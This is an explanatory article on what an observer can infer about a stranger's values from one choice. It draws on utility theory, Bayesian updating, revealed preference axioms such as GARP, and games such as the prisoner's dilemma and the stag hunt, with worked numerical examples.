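# Inferring what another agent values from a single encounter

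## What is being inferred, and what one encounter provides

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what an agent values from what it says and does. The usual methods need many observations, such as a year of a shopper's receipts or a long run of experimental trials. In a one-shot encounter, the observer gets only one observation, doesn't know how the agent behaved before, and doesn't expect to meet the agent again. The stranger makes a single claim or choice, and the observer must then decide how to treat her, such as whether to lend to her, trade with her, or leave her alone. The question is what the observer can conclude about her values from that one act.

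Answers to how much one encounter reveals about someone's values range from "almost nothing" to "a fair amount", partly because people mean different things by knowing what someone values. Knowing how much a stranger would risk for tea is knowing a good deal more than that she prefers it to coffee, and it takes a different kind of evidence.

### Utility functions, ordinal and cardinal

A utility function represents what an agent values by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Formally, a function u represents an agent's preferences if, for any two outcomes A and B, u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when the agent does not prefer A to B. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete (the agent can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). The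 function only describes the agent's preferences, so an agent can have one without ever having calculated it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses a holiday example to distinguish the two main kinds of utility function. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. An ordinal utility function represents only this ranking. It can assign Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff the numbers 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 100, because both sets put the cities in the same order.

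Ordinal numbers only rank outcomes, so they are no use for judging gambles. Suppose one gamble gives equal chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives equal chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the four outcomes the same, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better. Since the same ranking is consistent with both results, it doesn't support either one.

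A cardinal utility function also gives the relative size of the differences, for instance whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring this with lotteries. Offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she no longer cares which she gets. Say she reaches that point when the chance is 3/4. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, then Bangkok is worth

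1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. The method assumes that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended this assumption by proving that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility when its preferences over lotteries satisfy a few conditions, including completeness and transitivity.

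The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, still three-quarters of the way up. Any two such scales for the same preferences are related by u′ = a·u + b, where a > 0 (here u′ = 4u + 1), and all such scales represent the traveller's preferences equally well. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and units, but whichever of two temperature differences is larger in Celsius is also larger in Fahrenheit. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is therefore unique except for its zero and its unit.

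That leftover freedom matters to anyone deciding how to treat a stranger. Two people can have the same ranking and the same 3/4 even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. So even a perfect measurement of the stranger's utility would not show whether she would gain more from a favour than the observer would lose by doing it.

Scholars also dispute whether utilities measured with gambles mean anything when no gamble is involved. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, cites the statistician Leonard Savage, who cautioned against confusing the von Neumann–Morgenstern function with the older idea of utility in riskless situations, and the economist Kenneth Arrow, who called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Not everyone accepts, then, that an observer can use how a stranger gambles to predict how she will divide a sure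 sum.

Players can know each other's ordinal utility for money without knowing their cardinal utility for it. Harsanyi (1967) pointed out in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* that players can usually assume that every other player prefers more money to less. They then know each other's ordinal utility for money before anyone has moved, but they may not know how much risk another player would take to gain a given amount.

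### What the observer has to go on

The most obvious evidence is what the stranger chose and which options they turned down. Choosing Cardiff over Bangkok is more informative than choosing Cardiff over a night in the airport, since almost anyone would avoid the airport. A choice is therefore hardly evidence unless we know the alternatives.

The stranger may also rank all three cities in a sentence, which would tell us more than her choice did, but she can say this whether or not it is true.

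The time an agent takes to decide is also evidence of what she values. Gates, Callaway and colleagues, in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, start from the difference between an instant "Yes!" to an invitation and a hesitant "…yes". Timing is attractive as evidence because a choice alone reveals little about the strength of a preference. As Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) observe in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, a person picks the same option whether she finds it twice as valuable as the alternative or ten times as valuable. Decisions tend to be quicker when the gap in value is wide.

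Bavard and colleagues tested whether people can use decision times to infer what someone values. Sixteen participants repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing points between themselves and another person, and 46 observers then estimated how selfish or generous each participant was. When observers saw only the choices, their final estimates had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the true preferences (1 would be perfect agreement). When they saw only the decision times, the correlation was 0.41. With both, it was again 0.84, so the timing added nothing measurable for these observers once they could see the choices. Because each observer saw twelve decisions per participant, the experiment shows that decision times carry usable information about values, but not that a single decision time does.

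A quick answer is also easy to misread. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (2015) reports that selfish and generous choices took equally long once the researchers controlled for how strongly each person preferred the option they chose. Speed is a clue to the strength of someone's preference, but it does not by itself show whether she is generous or selfish.

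Finally, the observer has some knowledge of people in general, which may outweigh everything else in a single encounter. This knowledge is not always reliable. When Bavard and colleagues showed observers neither choices nor times, the observers mostly relied on their own preferences, and generous observers guessed that others were generous.

The observer mainly lacks ways to check an interpretation of the stranger's choice. The observer cannot watch her choose again to learn whether the first choice was a slip, or vary the options to learn what would have changed her choice. The observer also cannot see what she believed about her options when she chose. A stranger who does not expect to meet the observer again has no reputation to protect, so she has less reason to be honest. But if she is generous anyway, the observer can rule out concern for her reputation as a selfish motive.

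### Types, odds and expected value

The stranger's actions may depend on what she thinks the observer values and on what she thinks the observer believes about her, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by using types, which are possible versions of the other player, each with its own values and beliefs. The observer reasons as if the stranger, who knows her own type, had been drawn at random from a mixed population, and assigns a probability to each type.

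The probabilities that the observer gives to the types before seeing the stranger act are the prior, and those after seeing her act are the posterior. The likelihood ratio connects them. It is how many times more probable the observed act is if she is one type than if she is another. Bayes's rule, in its odds form, is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a stranger with ten coins gives the observer five. She might be a sharer, who values an even split, or a keeper, who values only her own coins. The observer thinks one person in four is a sharer, so the prior odds are 1 to 3. Sharers give half 80% of the time. Keepers do it 20% of the time, by mistake or for the sake of appearances. The likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4, so the posterior odds are 4 to 3. The gift raises the probability that she is a sharer from 25% to 4/7, or about 57%.

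The evidence affects the conclusion only through the likelihood ratio. If both types were equally likely to give half, the ratio would be 1 and the observer would learn nothing. The prior comes from outside the encounter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* compares it to a doctor's knowledge of how common each disorder is among similar patients. The prior need not be exact. If the observer knew only that the prior odds were between 1 to 5 and 1 to 1, the posterior probability would be between 44% and 80%.

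The likelihoods also rest on assumptions, which strongly affect the result in the coin example. Suppose other people were watching and keepers give half 60% of the time in front of an audience. The ratio falls to 4/3 and the posterior probability to 4/13, about 31%, even though the stranger has done exactly the same thing. The list of types matters as well. If the observer has overlooked a swindler who gives away five coins now in order to borrow fifty later, then 57% is only an upper limit on the probability that she is a sharer.

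To turn these probabilities into a decision, the observer needs expected value, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, summed over the results. When the values are utilities, this is called expected utility. Suppose that lending to a sharer would earn the observer 30 coins and lending to a keeper would lose 20. Before the stranger acted, the expected value of lending was 1/4 × 30 − 3/4 × 20 = −7.5 coins. It is about +8.6 after the private gift, when the posterior is 4/7, and about −4.6 after the public gift, when the posterior is 4/13. An observer who cares only about expected coins should therefore lend only after the private gift.

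### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

Much of the work on strangers uses one game, the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting.

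| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (0, 5) |
| **Row defects** | T, S (5, 0) | P, P (1, 1) |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, S the "sucker" payoff, T the temptation to defect and P the punishment for mutual defection. The numbers are an example, and any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce the dilemma. Row does better by defecting whether Column cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), so defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for Column, so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, and each player needs to know only their own payoffs.

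The argument for defecting depends on the game being played only once. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the players did not defect in every round. John Nash commented that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. In a long series, players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves, which they can't do in a single round.

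What an observer can learn about a stranger's values from a single prisoner's dilemma depends on what the numbers in the payoff table stand for. If they are her utilities, and she is rational, she will defect, and the observer learns nothing new by watching her do it. The observer can learn something when the numbers are coins or years in prison and her utilities are unknown. If she then cooperates, she presumably cares about something besides her own coins, unless she has misread the table. Defection is harder to interpret, because she may be indifferent to the other player, or she may like mutual cooperation best but expect the other player to defect.

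### Four answers

Some economists and philosophers hold that one choice reveals almost nothing, because the revealed preference method shows only that the agent considers the chosen option at least as good as the available ones they rejected. Another objection is that if acts come from beliefs and desires together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory describes the standard view, then watching behaviour alone cannot separate values from beliefs and errors. Psychologists such as Jern, Lucas and Kemp, however, propose that people infer preferences by inverting a model of how others make decisions, which makes a single choice usable evidence, though seldom conclusive. A further view is that how much can be inferred depends on the form of the encounter. A traveller who picks Bangkok over Amsterdam reveals how she ranks the two, while one who names the chance of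 Cardiff at which she would give up Bangkok puts a number on her preference.

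## The case that a single choice reveals almost nothing

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases, without first measuring utility. Economists have since developed this idea into revealed preference theory, which they mostly apply to records of many purchases. Under this theory, a single purchase reveals little about a stranger's values, because people with very different values can make the same purchase.

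### Why one purchase cannot be inconsistent

A basket is a list of quantities, such as 6 kilos of rice and 4 kilos of beans, or (6, 4) for short. Economists now call Samuelson's condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. A shopper violates it if she buys basket A when she could have afforded a different basket B, and on another occasion buys B when she could have afforded A.

Suppose rice and beans both cost 1 coin a kilo, and a shopper with 10 coins buys 6 kilos of rice and 4 of beans. Later rice costs 2 coins a kilo, beans still cost 1, and with 16 coins she buys 7 kilos of rice and 2 of beans. She could have bought her first basket again for exactly 16 coins, and her second basket would have cost only 9 coins at the old prices. If she always likes having more rice and beans, no fixed ranking of baskets explains both purchases.

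The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, so a shopper can satisfy it and still go round in a circle, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, covers circles of any length. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set it out, a shopper who buys A reveals that A is at least as good as B if B would have cost no more, and that A is strictly better if B would have cost less. In symbols, buying xᵗ at prices pᵗ reveals that xᵗ is at least as good as xˢ when

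pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·xˢ,

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. The shopper satisfies GARP if her purchases never form a circle that includes a strict preference. GARP therefore allows for ties. If she buys (6, 4) on Monday and (3, 7) on Tuesday, with 10 coins and prices of 1 on both days, she violates the weak axiom but not GARP, since she may like the two baskets equally.

In *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (discussion paper 1964, journal article 1967), Afriat showed that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous and increasing utility function makes every purchase the best the shopper could afford. The function can always be chosen to be concave, which means roughly that further units never add more utility than earlier ones did.

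No single purchase can violate either axiom, so any test of consistency needs a second choice. Violating the weak axiom takes two different baskets, each chosen when the other was affordable. Violating GARP takes a cycle with a strict preference in it, but the only possible cycle with one purchase runs from (6, 4) back to itself, and that preference would be strict only if (6, 4) cost less than itself. Because one purchase always satisfies GARP, Afriat's theorem implies that some increasing utility function fits it.

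The proof by Dziewulski and colleagues shows how to build such a function. For a single purchase, the function assigns each basket a constant plus a positive multiple of the basket's cost at the prices the shopper faced. A shopper with this function cares only about the market value of her basket, and since she spent all her coins, whatever she bought was as good as anything else she could have bought. This is an implausible account of anyone's taste in food, but the purchase is consistent with it.

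Even this much depends on assuming that the shopper prefers more to less. Otherwise, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a utility function that gives every basket the same number explains any set of purchases, however large. Reny (2014), in *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, mentions another trivial function, which gives 1 to whatever the shopper bought and 0 to everything else. He excludes both by requiring that any basket she could have bought with money left over give her strictly less utility than the one she chose. That requirement is reasonable for goods like rice, but an observer watching a stranger choose how long to stay at a party can't assume that the stranger prefers to stay longer.

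### One basket and three utility functions

If we see only the first purchase from the example, we know that the stranger has 10 coins, both prices are 1, and she buys (6, 4). She could have afforded any basket with x + y ≤ 10, where x is kilos of rice and y is kilos of beans, so she likes (6, 4) at least as well as each of those baskets. If she prefers more to less, she also likes (6, 4) strictly better than any basket costing under 10 coins, such as (5, 4), and likes any basket with more of both goods, such as (7, 5), better than (6, 4).

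That leaves the baskets she couldn't afford but which contain less of one good than (6, 4) does. The basket (9, 2) costs 11 coins and has 3 more kilos of rice than (6, 4) but 2 fewer of beans. Her purchase does not show whether she would prefer it. The purchase also does not rank most of the rejected baskets against each other. She turned down both (2, 8) and (8, 2), and the observer cannot tell which she would take if those were the only two on offer.

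Many utility functions agree on the purchase and disagree about nearly everything else. Here are three:

| Utility function | What the stranger is like | What she buys if rice costs 2 and she has 10 coins | (9, 2) compared with (6, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x^0.6 · y^0.4 | Spends 60% of her money on rice | (3, 4) | Worse |
| min(2x, 3y) | Wants 3 kilos of rice with every 2 of beans | (3.75, 2.5) | Worse |
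| x + y | Cares only about total weight | (0, 10) | Better |

A buyer with the Cobb–Douglas utility function x^0.6 · y^0.4 always spends 60% of her money on rice and 40% on beans. With 10 coins and prices of 1, she buys 6 units of rice and 4 of beans. A buyer with min(2x, 3y) gets nothing from rice that lacks matching beans, so she buys where 2x = 3y. Since x + y = 10, she also buys (6, 4). A buyer with x + y equally likes every basket that uses up her coins, including (6, 4).

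When the price of rice doubles, the three buyers buy different amounts. The Cobb–Douglas buyer still spends 6 coins on rice, which now buys 3 kilos, and 4 coins on beans. The buyer who wants fixed proportions needs 2x + y = 10 and 2x = 3y, so she buys 3.75 kilos of rice and 2.5 kilos of beans. The buyer who cares about weight now gets twice as much per coin from beans, so she stops buying rice.

The observer can't limit the possibilities to these three. At the new prices, (6, 4) costs 16 coins, so a stranger with 10 can't afford it, and buying something else doesn't contradict her earlier choice. Any basket that uses up her 10 coins, from (0, 10) to (5, 0), would satisfy GARP alongside the first purchase. Without further assumptions, her first purchase doesn't narrow down what she will do with 10 coins at these prices.

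The axioms don't include probability, so they can't rule out x + y on the grounds that a buyer who is indifferent among so many baskets would land on (6, 4) only by luck. Excluding ties would not help much either. *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2013) distinguishes Afriat's approach, in which the observer sees one of the options the agent would have been content with, from Marcel Richter's, in which the observer sees all of them. Even if the observer learned that (6, 4) was the only basket the stranger would have accepted, the stranger might still care almost entirely about weight, with a very slight liking for the six-to-four mix. She would then buy almost nothing but beans once rice cost twice as much.

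The purchase also doesn't show what she was trying to do. She may have had 10 coins and got the most out of them, or she may have wanted a certain level of satisfaction and found the cheapest way to reach it. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024) proves that these two descriptions are equivalent under mild conditions, and that GARP tests both when the data are finite. An observer might conclude that (6, 4) was all the stranger could afford when she in fact had 50 coins and stopped once she had enough.

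### What the purchase does establish

The purchase is more informative about budgets under which the stranger could buy (6, 4) again. Suppose rice costs 2 coins and she has 16, exactly enough for (6, 4). If she buys x kilos of rice and spends the rest on beans, her basket is (x, 16 − 2x), which would have cost 16 − x coins at the old prices. If x is more than 6, that is less than 10 coins, so she would be choosing a basket that she had already revealed to be strictly worse than (6, 4). A consistent stranger therefore buys at most 6 kilos of rice. The three buyers in the table would buy 4.8, 6 and 0 kilos, all within this limit.

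Econometricians call this partial identification, because the data leave a set of possible values instead of a single one. Here the set runs from 0 to 6 kilos, out of the 8 kilos that 16 coins could have bought.

With two more assumptions, the purchase also reveals one exchange rate. Suppose the stranger's preferences are smooth, so that her willingness to swap rice for beans changes gradually, and convex, so that she likes a mixture of two equally good baskets at least as well as either. At (6, 4) she must then be willing to swap a little rice for the same weight of beans. If she valued a little more rice above the beans it would cost her, she would have bought more rice. For the Cobb–Douglas buyer, the number of kilos of beans worth one kilo of rice is

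0.6y / 0.4x,

which is 1 at (6, 4).

This rate holds only at the basket she bought and only for small swaps. The buyer who cares about weight always trades at 1 to 1, but the Cobb–Douglas buyer at (3, 7) would give up beans at a rate of 3.5 kilos per kilo of rice. The buyer who wants fixed proportions has no such rate at (6, 4), since extra rice without beans is useless to her. If the stranger had bought 10 kilos of rice and no beans, the observer would have learned only that rice was worth at least as much to her as the same weight of beans, because she had no beans left to give up.

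Most strangers choose from a short list, not along a budget line. A traveller who picks one city from ten shows that she prefers it to the other nine, which settles 9 of the 45 pairwise comparisons. If she has no ties, there are 3,628,800 ways for her to rank the ten cities, and her choice rules out 90% of them, leaving 362,880. The observer then knows which city to offer her again, but not which to offer if that one is sold out.

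Prices can also bound how much more a buyer values one thing than another, although ordinary revealed preference theory makes little use of them for this. In *Revealed cardinal preference*, Sákovics (2013) imagines a consumer who buys good B when A costs 1 and B costs 3, then switches to A when B falls to 2 and A stays at 1. Her choices satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) even though they look irrational, because the observer does not know her budget and she may have had less than 2 to spend the second time.

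Sákovics proposes dropping the budget and assuming that a coin is worth about the same to her on both occasions. Her purchase of B then shows that she values it at least 2 coins more than A, and her purchase of A shows that she values B at most 1 coin more. These can't both be true, so the switch now counts as inconsistent. Under the same assumption, an observer who sees only the purchase of B can conclude that she values B at least 2 coins more than A, but can't set an upper limit. That conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption. If she had the money for A but someone else was paying for B, the price of B doesn't show what it was worth to her.

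### The last apple

All of this assumes that the stranger ranks two options the same way whatever else is available. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, denies that she must. He imagines a dinner guest who politely takes nothing rather than the last apple in the fruit basket, but who would have taken an apple if there had been two. Adding a second apple reverses her choice between the first apple and nothing, which violates the weak axiom. Her behavior is still sensible, because she likes apples but dislikes taking the last one.

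Sen concludes that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused". He argues that deciding whether choices are consistent requires referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. An observer who sees only the dinner with one apple is in a worse position than someone checking the axioms, because nothing looks wrong. The guest chose nothing when she could have had an apple, so an observer using the usual method would infer that she likes having nothing at least as much as having an apple. Anyone who stopped offering her apples for that reason would have misread her.

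Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a similar reversal in 1957. A diner orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but orders steak when frog's legs are on the menu too. The usual explanation is that frog's legs suggest a competent kitchen. The longer menu changes what the diner believes about the steak, whereas the dinner guest knows all about the apple and still leaves it.

Defenders of the axioms reply that the options need a fuller description. The guest chose between taking the last apple and leaving it for someone else, not just between an apple and nothing. When there are two apples, "taking the last apple" is not among her options. With the options described this way, she never reverses a preference, so her choices don't violate the axioms.

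The reply is right about the guest, but if a description may include everything else on the table, no option ever appears on two menus, and no pattern of choices across menus can violate the axioms. The observer also can't infer from the guest declining the last apple at this dinner whether she would take one from a full bowl. To avoid this, the observer has to decide which features of the menu matter to the guest and leave out the rest. It probably matters to her that an apple is the last one, and probably not that it is on the left, but judging this requires knowledge about what people value, which the observer was hoping to get from the choice. An observer who sees only one dinner cannot vary the number of apples to check the description.

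### How many choices would be enough

In principle, a finite number of choices is enough to expose inconsistency. Reny proved that if no utility function could explain how a consumer responds to prices and incomes, some finite set of her choices violates GARP. He did not show that the set is small, or that an observer would see those choices.

In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) imagine an analyst who watches a consumer buy groceries ten times at different prices and finds no violation of rationality. The consumer may be rational, or ten purchases may be too few to show that she isn't, much as a student who guesses can pass a ten-question multiple-choice exam. With only one purchase, the test has no power because every consumer passes.

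Gauthier and colleagues assume that there is a limit to how fast demand can change with prices and incomes, and that the analyst sees purchases at randomly drawn prices and incomes. Any rule that fits enough of these purchases must then be close to the consumer's true behaviour at other prices too. The number of purchases that guarantees this rises steeply with the precision required. With two goods, the main term in their general formula grows with the fifth power of precision, so halving the permitted error multiplies that term by at least 32. The formula gives an upper limit on the number needed, and fewer purchases may be enough for real consumers. They also caution that using the formula requires knowing how fast demand can change, which may be hard to determine.

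Recovering the utility function is harder than testing whether one exists. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, show that even a long series of accurate estimates of someone's preferences can lead to a useless utility function. If a function v represents her preferences, then so do v/2, v/3, v/4 and so on, with a constant added to each so that the values don't all shrink to zero. These functions all rank the options exactly as v does, but they approach a function that gives every option the same value, which represents someone who is indifferent between all the options.

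When the options are sums of money that depend on uncertain events, and the agent prefers more money to less, an observer can recover her preferences from a large enough experiment in which she chooses between two options at a time. In several standard models of choice under uncertainty, the observer can also recover a suitable utility function. This works even if she sometimes chooses the wrong option, as long as she is more likely to choose the one she prefers. But these results depend on the number of choices growing, so they don't show that a single choice reveals much.

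Analysts often get a precise answer from limited data by assuming more. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, analyses a survey in which residents of the Southern Appalachians repeatedly chose among plans to repair damage from acid rain. Assuming little more than that people prefer more money and healthier ecosystems, he can conclude only that the average household would pay between $44 and $210 for a given set of improvements. A mixed logit, a standard statistical model, gives $49 from the same survey. Banzhaf points out that such models get much of their precision from assumptions about the form of the utility function and about how tastes and errors vary.

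His method requires repeated choices from each household, or from a group of people who the analyst assumes have the same tastes. Suppose a stranger agrees once to pay $30 for such a plan when she could have declined and paid nothing. If she understood the offer, the plan was worth at least $30 to her, but it could have been worth $31 or $3,000. To judge which is more likely, the observer needs some idea of what people in general would pay.

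## The case that values cannot be separated from beliefs and errors

A stranger who pays $30 for a plan to repair damage from acid rain may wrongly believe that it will also clean the water in her own well. If so, her payment shows what clean well water is worth to her, and perhaps nothing about how much she values forests. Agents act on both what they want and what they believe, and sometimes they make mistakes. An observer who sees only the act has to decide how much of it to attribute to values, beliefs and error. Several philosophers and economists argue that a single act isn't enough evidence to decide this, and some argue that even a lifetime of acts wouldn't be.

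### Hare or stag

In the stag hunt, two hunters decide separately whether to go after a hare or a stag. Either can catch a hare alone, but catching the stag takes both. Suppose a hare is worth 3 to the stranger, going home with nothing is worth 0, and a share of the stag is worth v. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so the observer can fix the first two numbers as long as she prefers a hare to nothing. She thinks the other hunter will join her with probability p. Hunting hare gives her 3 for certain and hunting stag gives her p·v on average, so she does better with the hare when

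p < 3/v.

She should take the hare whenever her trust in the other hunter is below 3/4 if a share of the stag is worth 4 to her, below 3/8 if it is worth 8, and below 1/100 if it is worth 300. So a stranger who takes the hare may value the stag at any amount. Choosing the stag is more informative. Her trust can't be more than 1, so a share of the stag must be worth at least 3 to her, the value of a hare, whatever she believes about the other hunter.

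The observer can learn more about v by assuming something about trust. Suppose that v is either 4 or 8, with equal probability, and that every level of trust from 0 to 1 is equally likely in both cases. A stranger with v = 4 then takes the hare 3/4 of the time, and one with v = 8 takes it 3/8 of the time. The likelihood ratio is 2, so seeing her take the hare raises the probability that v = 4 from 1/2 to 2/3. But if nobody in this forest trusts a stranger more than 3/8, both types always take the hare and the observer learns nothing about v from her choice.

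Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon revealed preference, because choices reveal preferences only when combined with beliefs. He thinks its defenders were rightly concerned that economics should be testable, but mistook this for a demand that economists avoid referring to subjective states. In his view, games illustrate the mistake especially vividly. An economist who declines to mention the hunter's trust still needs a value for p to infer v from the hunter's choice.

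### Binmore's defence

The game theorist Ken Binmore defends inferring payoffs from choices, a position that Lehtinen (2011) describes and disputes in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*. Binmore takes two players, Adam and Eve, in a prisoner's dilemma and asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve would cooperate. If Adam would defect, Binmore assigns a larger payoff to defecting in that case. He then asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve would defect. The payoffs record Adam's answers, so Binmore considers it a fallacy to say that Adam defects because his payoff is higher. He also holds that if a player cooperates, the game was not a prisoner's dilemma for that player.

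Binmore's questions avoid the problem of belief because Adam knows Eve's move in each one. The same method would work in the stag hunt. If a stranger takes the hare even when she knows the other hunter has committed to the stag, she must value a share of the stag at 3 or less.

The player the observer watched chose without knowing the other player's move. Lehtinen objects that fixing that move turns the game into an individual decision. He accepts that payoffs describe what players would choose in such hypothetical situations, but points out that this gives nobody a way to find out what the payoffs are. Binmore assumes that someone already knows what the players choose in some situations, and deduces what they will choose in others. He does not claim that anyone has collected this information. When two strangers meet for the first time, the observer has no such knowledge.

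Lehtinen also gives an example of how a choice in a game can mislead. Player 1 picks left or right, and player 2 then picks one of two outcomes on that side.

| Player 1's move | Outcomes open to player 2 | Payoffs (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A or D | A = (2, 4), D = (0, 3) |
| Right | B or C | B = (3, 2), C = (0, 3) |

Player 1 likes B best, but if she goes right, player 2 will choose C instead of B and leave her with nothing. So she goes left and gets A. An observer who took her move as a choice of A over B would wrongly conclude that she prefers A.

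In games, players can have preferences that none of their own choices could reveal. Lehtinen borrows an example from Hausman in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth. Darcy's payoffs are 3 if she accepts, 2 if he doesn't propose and 1 if she refuses, so he should propose only if he thinks she is more likely than not to accept. If he doesn't propose, he may be indifferent to her, or he may want to marry her but think she would probably refuse. No one can test his preference by offering him a choice between being accepted and being refused, because Elizabeth makes that choice.

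Lehtinen agrees with Binmore that a rational player defects if the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma really are her utilities, but they disagree about whether her choice in the game can make those payoffs her utilities. The wider dispute continues among philosophers. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck rejects several recent attempts to rehabilitate the theory.

### How little equilibrium rules out

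Game theorists usually assume that play is in equilibrium. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each player does the best she can given her type, her beliefs about the other players' types and the strategies those types follow. Ledyard (1986), in *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium*, found that almost any behaviour could be the equilibrium of some game, so assuming equilibrium rules out very little.

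His result applies to any set of undominated strategies in a Bayesian game where the players give every type a positive probability. A strategy is undominated if no alternative is better whatever the others do. One can then stretch or compress each player's utility scale, keeping all her outcomes in the same order, until those strategies form an equilibrium. The stag hunt shows why. Suppose the stranger's trust is 1/2. With v = 4, the stag is worth 2 on average and she takes the hare. With v = 8, it is worth 4 and she goes after the stag. She ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases, so an observer who knows only her ranking can explain either choice as rational.

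Equilibrium does exclude dominated strategies, such as cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are utilities. In games with no dominated strategies, Ledyard's result implies that an observer who knows only ordinal utilities cannot rule out any choice as inconsistent with equilibrium.

Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, shows that a long record of choices doesn't necessarily help separate an agent's values from her beliefs. In his example, an analyst sees the weather each day and whether someone carries an umbrella. Suppose she gets a utility of 1 for carrying it in the rain or leaving it at home in the sun, and 0 otherwise. If the analyst assumes that she thought the chance of sun was 1/4 whenever she carried it and 3/4 whenever she left it, every sequence of decisions maximises her expected utility, even carrying the umbrella every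 day of a drought. Zambrano proves that any sequence of actions can be explained this way when the analyst knows neither the agent's utilities nor her beliefs.

He calls this a useful but extreme benchmark. In practice the analyst usually knows something about how people form beliefs. If the analyst knows that the umbrella carrier treats every day as alike and learns from the weather, her forecasts must eventually come close to the frequency of rain she has seen. A single fixed utility function then no longer explains every possible sequence. A one-shot encounter is too short for this to help, because the observer doesn't know what the stranger has already learned and won't see her learn more.

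### A stranger who doubts that the encounter is one-shot

If the stranger believes she might meet the observer again, she may be generous for purely selfish reasons. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*, argue that people can never be certain an encounter is one-shot while both parties are alive, and that mistaking a lasting relationship for a single meeting does them far more harm than the opposite mistake.

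The arithmetic is simple. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 coin and gives her partner 3, and the partner plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. In a single round, cooperating earns the stranger 2 coins and defecting earns her 3. Over ten rounds, cooperating earns 20 coins, while always defecting still earns only 3. If q is the probability that the relationship will last ten rounds, she does better by cooperating when

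2(1 − q) + 20q > 3,

which holds if q is more than 1/18, or about 6%. So a stranger who cares about nothing but her own coins will cooperate even when she is 90% sure that she will never see the observer again.

Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma either once or repeatedly, and each agent saw an imperfect clue about which it was. In one set of simulations, the agents formed the most accurate beliefs they could, but their willingness to cooperate could evolve. In one example, half the pairs met only once, and an agent who concluded that her encounter was one-shot was wrong 16% of the time. When repeated relationships lasted ten rounds on average, agents who believed they were in a one-shot encounter evolved to cooperate 96% of the time.

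In another set, the agents always defected when they believed an encounter was one-shot, but the amount of evidence they needed to believe this could evolve. With similar settings, they came to need so much that they cooperated in about 60% of the encounters that really were one-shot. Selection produced generosity to strangers in both sets, in one by changing what the agents were motivated to do and in the other by changing what they believed. An observer who saw one of these agents cooperate in a single encounter couldn't tell which had changed.

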